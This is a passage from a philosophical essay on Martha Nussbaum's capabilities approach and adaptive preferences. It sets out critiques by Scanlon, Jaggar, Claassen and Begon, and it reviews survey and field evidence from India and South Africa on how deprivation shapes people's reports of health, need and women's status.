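She reports this agreement without arguing for it, but her work suggests two reasons. The first is that slavery is permanent. According to Kao, the 2000 book allows the state to stop people from signing a capability away entirely, such as by selling themselves into slavery. A slave cannot take back his freedom the way someone who fasts can eat again tomorrow. The second reason would be dignity, since Nussbaum says a government may not make respectful treatment optional. She imagines a state that gives every citizen a penny and humiliates anyone who won't hand it back to buy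 respect. The dignity argument covers more cases, because it also counts against a legal status of slave that people could leave at will. It would not justify stopping a free man from living obediently in someone else's house.

### Dignity and reflective equilibrium

To justify choosing these ten items over others, Nussbaum starts from an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity, which she explains through examples. Adam Smith wrote that people who went without education were "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their character. Nussbaum thinks nobody would say this of a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head, or of one whose upbringing had stunted a capacity for cruelty. All these capacities may have some basis in human nature, so we cannot use human nature to decide which ones to develop.

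Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea, and she justifies the list by reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method, rather than trying to deduce it from dignity. Someone who uses this method compares a theory with the moral judgments she is most confident about. Where they conflict, she revises whichever seems weaker, and she continues until they fit. She does the same for rival theories. Nussbaum's criticism of Harsanyi and Brandt is part of this comparison, and she is not sure that the process will ever be complete.

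A wife's right to refuse sex shows how someone might argue for a new entitlement. For centuries most people did not regard it as a basic right. Nussbaum says that an advocate must do more than appeal to dignity and show how the right bears on other entitlements, such as women's health and their equality as citizens and workers. She adds that the quality of the argument matters, not the number of people who support it.

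### Desire, respect and Scanlon

If the quality of the argument for the list is what justifies it, it isn't obvious why anyone's desires should matter. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that desires matter only indirectly, because satisfying one may bring pleasure, which is good in itself, or because the desire may point towards something else that is good.

Nussbaum replies that Scanlon does not explain how, in the long run, anyone could justify a list of goods without some reference to desire. She also thinks he overlooks respect for persons, since politics should come from people and what matters to them, "not from heavenly norms". Scanlon can answer that respect is then the underlying value, and desire is again not part of the basic justification. Nussbaum grants much of this, but argues that giving weight to people's desires is a way of respecting them because human beings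 are active, striving creatures and desire is an intelligent part of them. She follows Aristotle in defining choice as a deliberative kind of desire, and takes Scanlon to separate the two as Kant did.

Nussbaum calls the difference between her view and Scanlon's narrow. It would be clearest if the vast majority of people, over a long period, did not want the capabilities on the list. Nussbaum says there might still be arguments for thinking the capabilities good for people, but one very important political reason would be lost. On Scanlon's view, presumably, we would lose only some evidence and some pleasure. Nussbaum's view seems right for a constitution, which people have to live under together. But it makes her case for freeing a whole society of contented slaves somewhat weaker than her case for freeing discontented ones.

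Nussbaum also treats people's desires as evidence for what belongs on the list. She thinks it important that people from many cultures agree on the list when they meet without intimidation or hierarchy, because such meetings can reveal something a philosopher has missed. She drew on cross-cultural academic discussions and on women's groups, and two items on the list show their influence.

Early versions of the list said little about property, which Nussbaum saw as only a means to other ends. At an American law school, she constantly heard libertarians appeal to property rights against redistribution, and she came to associate property rights with libertarianism. In India she found that equal inheritance and owning land in their own names mattered intensely to women. She concluded that she had been muddled and gave property a much more prominent place. She did not become a libertarian, since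 giving poor people land may require taking some from the rich, as West Bengal did.

Nussbaum's first draft of the list did not include relations with other species. Scandinavian participants insisted on the item, saying that for them a life without it could not be truly human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item was a romantic flourish when people were suffering. Nussbaum kept it but is less confident about it, partly because people who get used to nature can also get used to living without it.

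### Women who do not want to go back

For most other items, Nussbaum thinks the change goes in only one direction. Women who learn to read enjoy it and do not wish to become illiterate again. She says the same of health, sanitation, political liberties and standing up to domestic violence, and thinks nobody could plausibly tell Vasanti's story in reverse. In Elster's terms, these women have learned something rather than merely adapted again. This matters for justification because a political conception is hard to defend if people will not go on supporting it.

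Some women do return to housework or the veil. Nussbaum answers that they have changed what they do, but not their view of which opportunities women should have. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman, for example, regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory for all women in Pakistan. To refute Nussbaum, women who had enjoyed all the capabilities, and who were well informed and unafraid, would have to choose to deny them to every woman.

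This standard is very demanding, which makes awkward cases easy to dismiss. Some experienced women in Iran apparently campaigned for general restrictions. Nussbaum replies that they are extremely unlikely to have foreseen such a repressive regime, and that the regime has not been stable. But the Islamic Republic was already two decades old when she wrote this.

She also considers the objection that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it has created. She replies that the human personality has some structure of its own, and quotes the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. She thinks culture can blunt the desires for food, health and security but cannot altogether remove them. This is plausible for hunger but less so for literacy or the vote. Even the case of food is open to doubt, because the women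 near Mahabubnagar were severely malnourished and apparently did not think they were.

### "Haimanti" and the consent of men

The women in these cases wanted something for themselves. The list also requires men to give something up, and Nussbaum uses Tagore's "Haimanti" to explain why this is harder. On Nussbaum's reading, the husband who obeyed his father and let his wife die is nothing more than his habits where she is concerned. Tradition also protects his interests, so he has little reason to be discontented.

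She does not think such men undermine the list's justification, since the most relevant preferences are Haimanti's, and those support it. But they do affect its stability. At first, powerful men would accept women's equality only as a truce, without believing in it. Nussbaum therefore looks to later generations, and cites the Nordic countries as evidence that men can grow up to endorse equality. Until then, she wants governments to follow the list where it conflicts with informed desire. This is sensible advice, but it brings back the worry about regimes that justify themselves, because the list would have helped shape the men whose support is meant to confirm it.

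### Whose desires confirm the list?

In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum uses the list to decide whose desires may confirm it. Nussbaum trusts desires that people form when they are educated, secure and free from fear, and these conditions come largely from the list. If a woman rejects an item, Nussbaum can therefore dismiss her as uninformed or intimidated, while counting a woman who accepts it as support. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Keyword* page on overlapping consensus, Jaggar asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority.

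Nussbaum acknowledges the overlap. She says that these conditions make people's judgments more reliable, and it would be odd to prefer the testimony of frightened people. She can also point out that listening to Indian women changed her mind about property. But in both cases she describes, people asked for something and she added it or gave it more weight. When South Asian participants objected to the item on other species, she became less confident about it, but it was still on the list in 2011. Jaggar's objection would be weaker if Nussbaum had ever removed an item because poor women did not want it.

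### Paternalism

In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), the Dutch philosopher Rutger Claassen examined the cases in which Nussbaum lets governments promote functioning itself. He argued that some of these exceptions tend to expand, so paternalism might not remain exceptional. For example, if a threshold of health is a matter of basic justice, and people keep falling below it through their own choices, a government has a reason to manage those choices. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks it should. Nussbaum disagrees because she values choice, and she leaves many disputes over drugs and dangerous sports to ordinary politics. Her theory therefore does not require paternalism in these areas, though a legislature may still choose it.

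Terlazzo argues that a state can fail to respect people even if it coerces nobody. Nussbaum's approach leaves people free to live by their own convictions, and so gives them what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect. But a state that adopts the list refuses to recognise the value of preferences that conflict with it, and so denies people secondary recognition respect.

Nussbaum answers the general charge of paternalism with an analogy to religion. A state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without imposing a faith, and it can likewise protect opportunities that some citizens will never use. This is a good answer to a woman who wants to stay at home herself. It will not satisfy someone who believes that no woman should work outside the home, because the state openly rejects that belief. But a constitution that gave weight to that belief would hardly respect the women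 who wanted to work.

### Disabled people who reject an item

Nussbaum's rule is more uncomfortable when the person who does not want a capability is disabled. A deaf person may not want to hear, for example, but the list includes being able to use the senses. Critics worry that discounting such preferences treats disabled people as irrational and excludes them further. In *What Are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the British philosopher Jessica Begon replies that calling a preference "adaptive" can mean that it is a poor guide to the person's interests, or only that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. A government that adopts the second meaning can keep a service available to a disabled woman who is content without it, and need not tell her that she has misjudged her life. Nussbaum could accept this only by giving up her claim that preferences are a bad measure of quality of life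 for the same reasons that they are a bad basis for principles.

Begon's distinction leaves open whether the list describes the right entitlements. In *Capabilities for All?* (2017), she argues that entitlements to function in typical ways exclude people who can't or don't want to function that way, and proposes entitlements to control important areas of one's life instead. Nussbaum partly meets this objection. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she says that wheelchair users have trouble getting around because cities lack ramps and lifts, and that every society already caters to the limits of average people, for example by not building staircases that only giants can climb. On this view, a wheelchair user in an accessible city can move about freely and needs no cure. Hearing is harder to treat this way because the item on the list refers to the senses themselves.

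### Declining the opportunity

A capability standard may also do too little. Suppose the kiln offers women training and equal pay, and Jayamma turns the offer down because she still thinks moulding bricks is men's work. She now has the opportunity, but her working life has not changed.

Nussbaum could reply that the government may have more to do, because Jayamma may lack the confidence or the habit of critical reflection that a combined capability includes. But if refusing the job is enough to prove this, Jayamma can show that she has the capability only by taking the job, and the government is promoting functioning rather than capability. Nussbaum notices a related difficulty when she infers from Gujarat's high political participation that its citizens have the capability to vote. She says it seems hard to measure capability any other way, even though a person may be fully able to vote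 and choose not to.

The government would do better to examine the conditions in which Jayamma refused, including whether the training was any good, whether other women had taken it, and whether anyone would have punished her for accepting. If it found nothing wrong, Nussbaum should respect Jayamma's refusal as she respects a person's choice to fast. Nussbaum also expects education, safety and equal respect to make people's desires better informed over time, so that fewer people refuse out of habit. This is an empirical prediction, and a few interviews with women who had already changed their minds cannot establish it.

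## Surveys and field studies of adaptation to deprivation

Nussbaum's argument assumes that deprived people often lower their expectations to fit their circumstances, and she cites a survey taken from Sen's work as evidence. Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted it near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal. Many of the respondents were widows or widowers. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, identify the village as Singur and the investigators as B. D. Lal and S. C. Seal.

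According to Nussbaum, 45.6 percent of the widowers ranked their health as either "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of the widows did so, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen's *Objectivity and Position* (1992) gives no percentages, but says that widows reported hardly any "indifferent health" while widowers "complained massively about just that". The 45.6 percent may therefore count only the widowers who chose "indifferent" and exclude those who called themselves ill. If so, most of the gap concerns how men and women describe middling health, for which there is no clear medical standard.

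Neither Nussbaum nor Sen compares the answers with medical examinations of the same people, so the gap has several possible explanations. The widows may have overlooked their illnesses, or noticed them and kept quiet. Agarwal's work on concealment would suggest the latter, since a widow who depended on relatives had little to gain by complaining. Or the widowers may really have been sicker, for example because they were older. Nussbaum adds that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone, so some of the gap may come from men's high expectations.

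If doctors had confirmed that the widows were at least as ill as the widowers, this would show that the widows held false beliefs about their health, but not that they had stopped wanting to be healthy. Sen uses the survey to argue against measuring well-being by how satisfied people are, and the doctors' findings would be good evidence for that argument. They would be much weaker evidence against an informed-desire account, since Harsanyi would correct a false belief about health before counting anyone's preferences.

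### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen found a similar mismatch when he compared Indian states. At the time of his 1992 lecture, life expectancy was more than 70 years in Kerala and 57 in India as a whole, yet people in Kerala reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had extremely high death rates but reported very little illness. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen of the Harvard School of Public Health extended the comparison to the United States, where people reported the same illnesses even more than people in Kerala did, so these reports alone would rank Bihar as healthier than the United States.

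Sen explains this by Kerala's literacy rate, which was the highest in India, and its public health facilities, which were the most extensive. People who see doctors regularly are healthier, but they also learn to recognise what is wrong with them. Srinivasan and colleagues find that the differences between states persisted in surveys from the 1950s to 2014, with reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar. They advise caution, partly because the definition of illness changed. The earliest surveys counted people who had taken to their beds or given up normal activities, while later ones counted anyone who felt unwell.

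Some of Kerala's extra illness is probably real, because people there live long enough to develop the diseases of old age. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Dilip's study of 1995–96 survey data, in which the odds of reporting an ailment in Kerala were roughly four times as high for people over sixty as for younger adults. But Dilip also found that people in the highest-spending households were 41 percent more likely to report illness than those in the lowest-spending ones, which fits Sen's explanation better. Dilip suspected that easier access to health care creates artificial differences of this kind.

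### Tests on individuals

A comparison of whole states cannot show that the most deprived individuals report the least illness. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested whether they do, using three large Indian surveys from 1995 to 2004. They measured social position by education, and reasoned that if deprivation keeps people from recognizing their illnesses, those with the least schooling should report no more illness than others.

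Subramanian and colleagues found that people with less education reported more illness, not less. People with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting any illness. Compared with people who had studied beyond secondary school, they were 2.5 times as likely to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days, and 50 percent more likely to report it for the previous year. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what poor people say about their health. Srinivasan and colleagues later found that people of lower social and economic status also reported more illness in a 2014 national survey.

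These results are strong evidence against the idea that deprivation generally stops people from reporting hardship, but they don't rule out a weaker effect. If people without schooling were really five times as likely to be ill as graduates, they would be under-reporting illness even though they reported more of it than graduates did.

Measuring how much illness people fail to report requires medical tests. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both conditions. This need not be adaptation, because hypertension often has no symptoms, and a rich person who has never had her blood pressure taken would make the same mistake. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013),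 in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, likewise attribute bias in self-reports to unequal access to health care.

The Paniyas, a very poor tribal community in the Wayanad district of Kerala, are the case that looks most like adaptation. They reported fewer illnesses than other people despite much worse living conditions, according to *Is the “good” self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?*.

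| | Paniyas | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes of illness reported in a year | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Households below the poverty level | 83.7% | 38% |
| Households without a toilet | 52.2% | 6.0% |
| Households without electricity | 73% | 40% |

The researchers inferred from living conditions, not medical tests, that the Paniyas' reports of good health were misleading. In a separate exercise, members of the community rated the well-being of 90.6 percent of households as miserable. So the Paniyas may have underestimated how ill they were, but they had not come to think their lives were going well, and a government that asked only about illness would have missed their discontent. On Nussbaum's scheme of awareness, they had reached the first stage about their lives in general but not about their health.

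### What people think they need

Adaptation can also affect the standards people use to judge whether they have enough. Barr and Clark studied this in South Africa in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?* (2010), relating people's circumstances to their beliefs about what someone needs to get by and to live well. People with higher household incomes thought more income was necessary, as did people whose neighbours had higher incomes. People with more education thought more education was necessary. The income results match earlier European studies, as Barr and Clark point out in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Adaptation in a Developing Country Context* (2007).

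For health, the pattern was reversed. People who lived among many ill or disabled neighbours thought that more health was necessary to get by, presumably because they had seen what illness does to someone who has to earn a living. This is hard to reconcile with any general claim that people stop valuing whatever is scarce around them.

The findings on income and education fit adaptation but don't establish it. A person who thinks schooling necessary is more likely to stay at school, so her standard may have produced her education and not the reverse. Even someone whose standards have fallen can see that she does not meet them. Clark and Qizilbash surveyed people in three places in South Africa and found that some would call people poor only if they were very badly off. There was considerable poverty even by those standards, especially in households where few or no adults had work, though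 a government that relied on them would have underestimated it.

Psychologists who study happiness use "adaptation" more broadly, for any process by which people get used to a change. Miriam Teschl and Flavio Comim compared this research with the arguments of Sen and Nussbaum, and concluded that the critics of adaptive preferences had taken a particularly narrow view of adaptation, which can be good for people as well as bad. For example, it is good for someone who loses a leg to adapt and recover her spirits. Nussbaum could agree, given what she says about the short basketball player.

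Teschl and Comim don't think this answers the objection that people can score well on happiness surveys because they expect little. They suggest that the capability approach might be better served by "objective happiness", a measure the psychologist Daniel Kahneman bases on people's feelings at successive moments rather than their overall judgment of their lives. It would handle Vasanti's case fairly well, since she would have recorded pain and fear during her marriage even if she called them a wife's lot. It would be less useful for assessing the situation of someone who feels no distress about lacking a vote.

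### Cable television and wife-beating

Attitudes to women's position are harder to verify than reports of illness, because they can't be checked against medical tests. Sen notes that questionnaires have typically found no strong sense of inequality among rural Indian women. Some observers inferred from this that there was no "real" inequality, and even that asking about it introduced an alien idea into a harmonious way of life.

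Sen answered with death rates and population figures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. From a few months after birth until the age of 35 or 40, Indian women tended to die at higher rates than men, yet they reported no more illness and sometimes much less. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. He warned against treating a lack of protest as evidence that there was nothing to protest about.

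In the same paper, Sen argued that acceptance helps to produce inequality. Members of a household gain by cooperating but disagree over how to share the gains. Other things being equal, a wife gets a worse deal if she places less value on her own well-being, if her family thinks she contributes little, or if she would be worse off should cooperation break down. On this account, Vasanti's fear of destitution weakened her bargaining position whatever she thought about her rights, and a belief that wives must put up with violence would have weakened it further.

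Such beliefs can change fairly quickly. Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, followed individuals in rural India for three years as cable television reached some of their villages. After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy. Respondents also named fewer situations in which a husband could acceptably beat his wife and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, according to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007).

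Following the same people over time controls for fixed differences between villages, but the villages that got cable may already have been changing faster. Three years is also too short to show that new attitudes last. Researchers can't distinguish learning from adaptation in Elster's sense by studying only villages that gain television. They would have to see whether the new attitudes survived when people lost it again.

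Some of Jensen and Oster's respondents may also have changed their answers without changing their minds. If Baber is right that many women's survey answers only report the local rules, these women may have repeated their village's rule before cable came and one learned from television afterwards. Even a change in what people say could benefit women, since a woman who expects her neighbours to condemn her husband's violence has a better chance of getting help. Changes in behaviour, such as more women reporting assaults or leaving violent husbands, would be better evidence of a change of mind.

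If the change was sincere, it gives some support to both sides of the philosophical dispute. These villagers became less tolerant of violence without being given a list of central capabilities, and a defender of informed desire could say that they had just learned how other people live. But television also makes some ways of life glamorous, and Brandt did not allow prestige to influence his therapy. As with the SEWA videos, calling the change an improvement requires some view about whether women ought to put up with beatings.

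### How other people judge a woman who stays

In the survey *Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and colleagues gave ordinary people a description of a woman who endures domestic violence and asked about her state of mind, the right course of action and who was to blame. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, but they tended to see these attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. This is closer to the views of Baber and Narayan than to theories on which such a woman must be irrational or lack autonomy.

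Some respondents also tended to blame the victim. Seeing her as a free and rational agent may make this easier, an effect that feminist defenders of that description are unlikely to welcome. Judgments varied with respondents' gender and politics, but not with the cultural setting of the story. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that people call a woman's acceptance of abuse irrational only when she belongs to another culture.

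The survey is not evidence of how real women in violent marriages think. It also does not count against Nussbaum's rule for constitutions, because a person can believe both that Vasanti stayed for good reasons and that the police should have arrested her husband.

### What a perfect survey would leave open

Nussbaum's interviews fit some of these findings better than others. The malnourished women near Mahabubnagar resemble the people with undiagnosed hypertension. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay is to be expected if people judge what income is sufficient by what they and their neighbours earn. But the Mahabubnagar women fit poorly with Barr and Clark's result on health, and with the finding that the least educated Indians report the most illness. Perhaps people readily notice when a neighbour falls ill and can't work, but have nothing to compare their malnutrition with when everyone in the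 village shares it.

The choice between Nussbaum's theory and its rivals matters more if adaptation is common. If the most deprived people usually complain the most, a government that simply listens to them will send much of its help to the right places. The theories give different advice only where people don't complain or complain about the wrong things. Surveys also matter to Nussbaum's case because she counts people's desires as part of the support for her list. To test her claim that women who gain these capabilities do not want to go back, researchers could follow such women for many years and ask them in private.

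Even perfect data would not settle the main disagreement. Suppose every woman in a district knows the alternatives, fears nobody and answers a survey honestly, and a fifth of them say that a husband may beat a disobedient wife. A subjective welfarist would count their view when choosing constitutional principles and Nussbaum would not, even if both accepted every figure in the survey.
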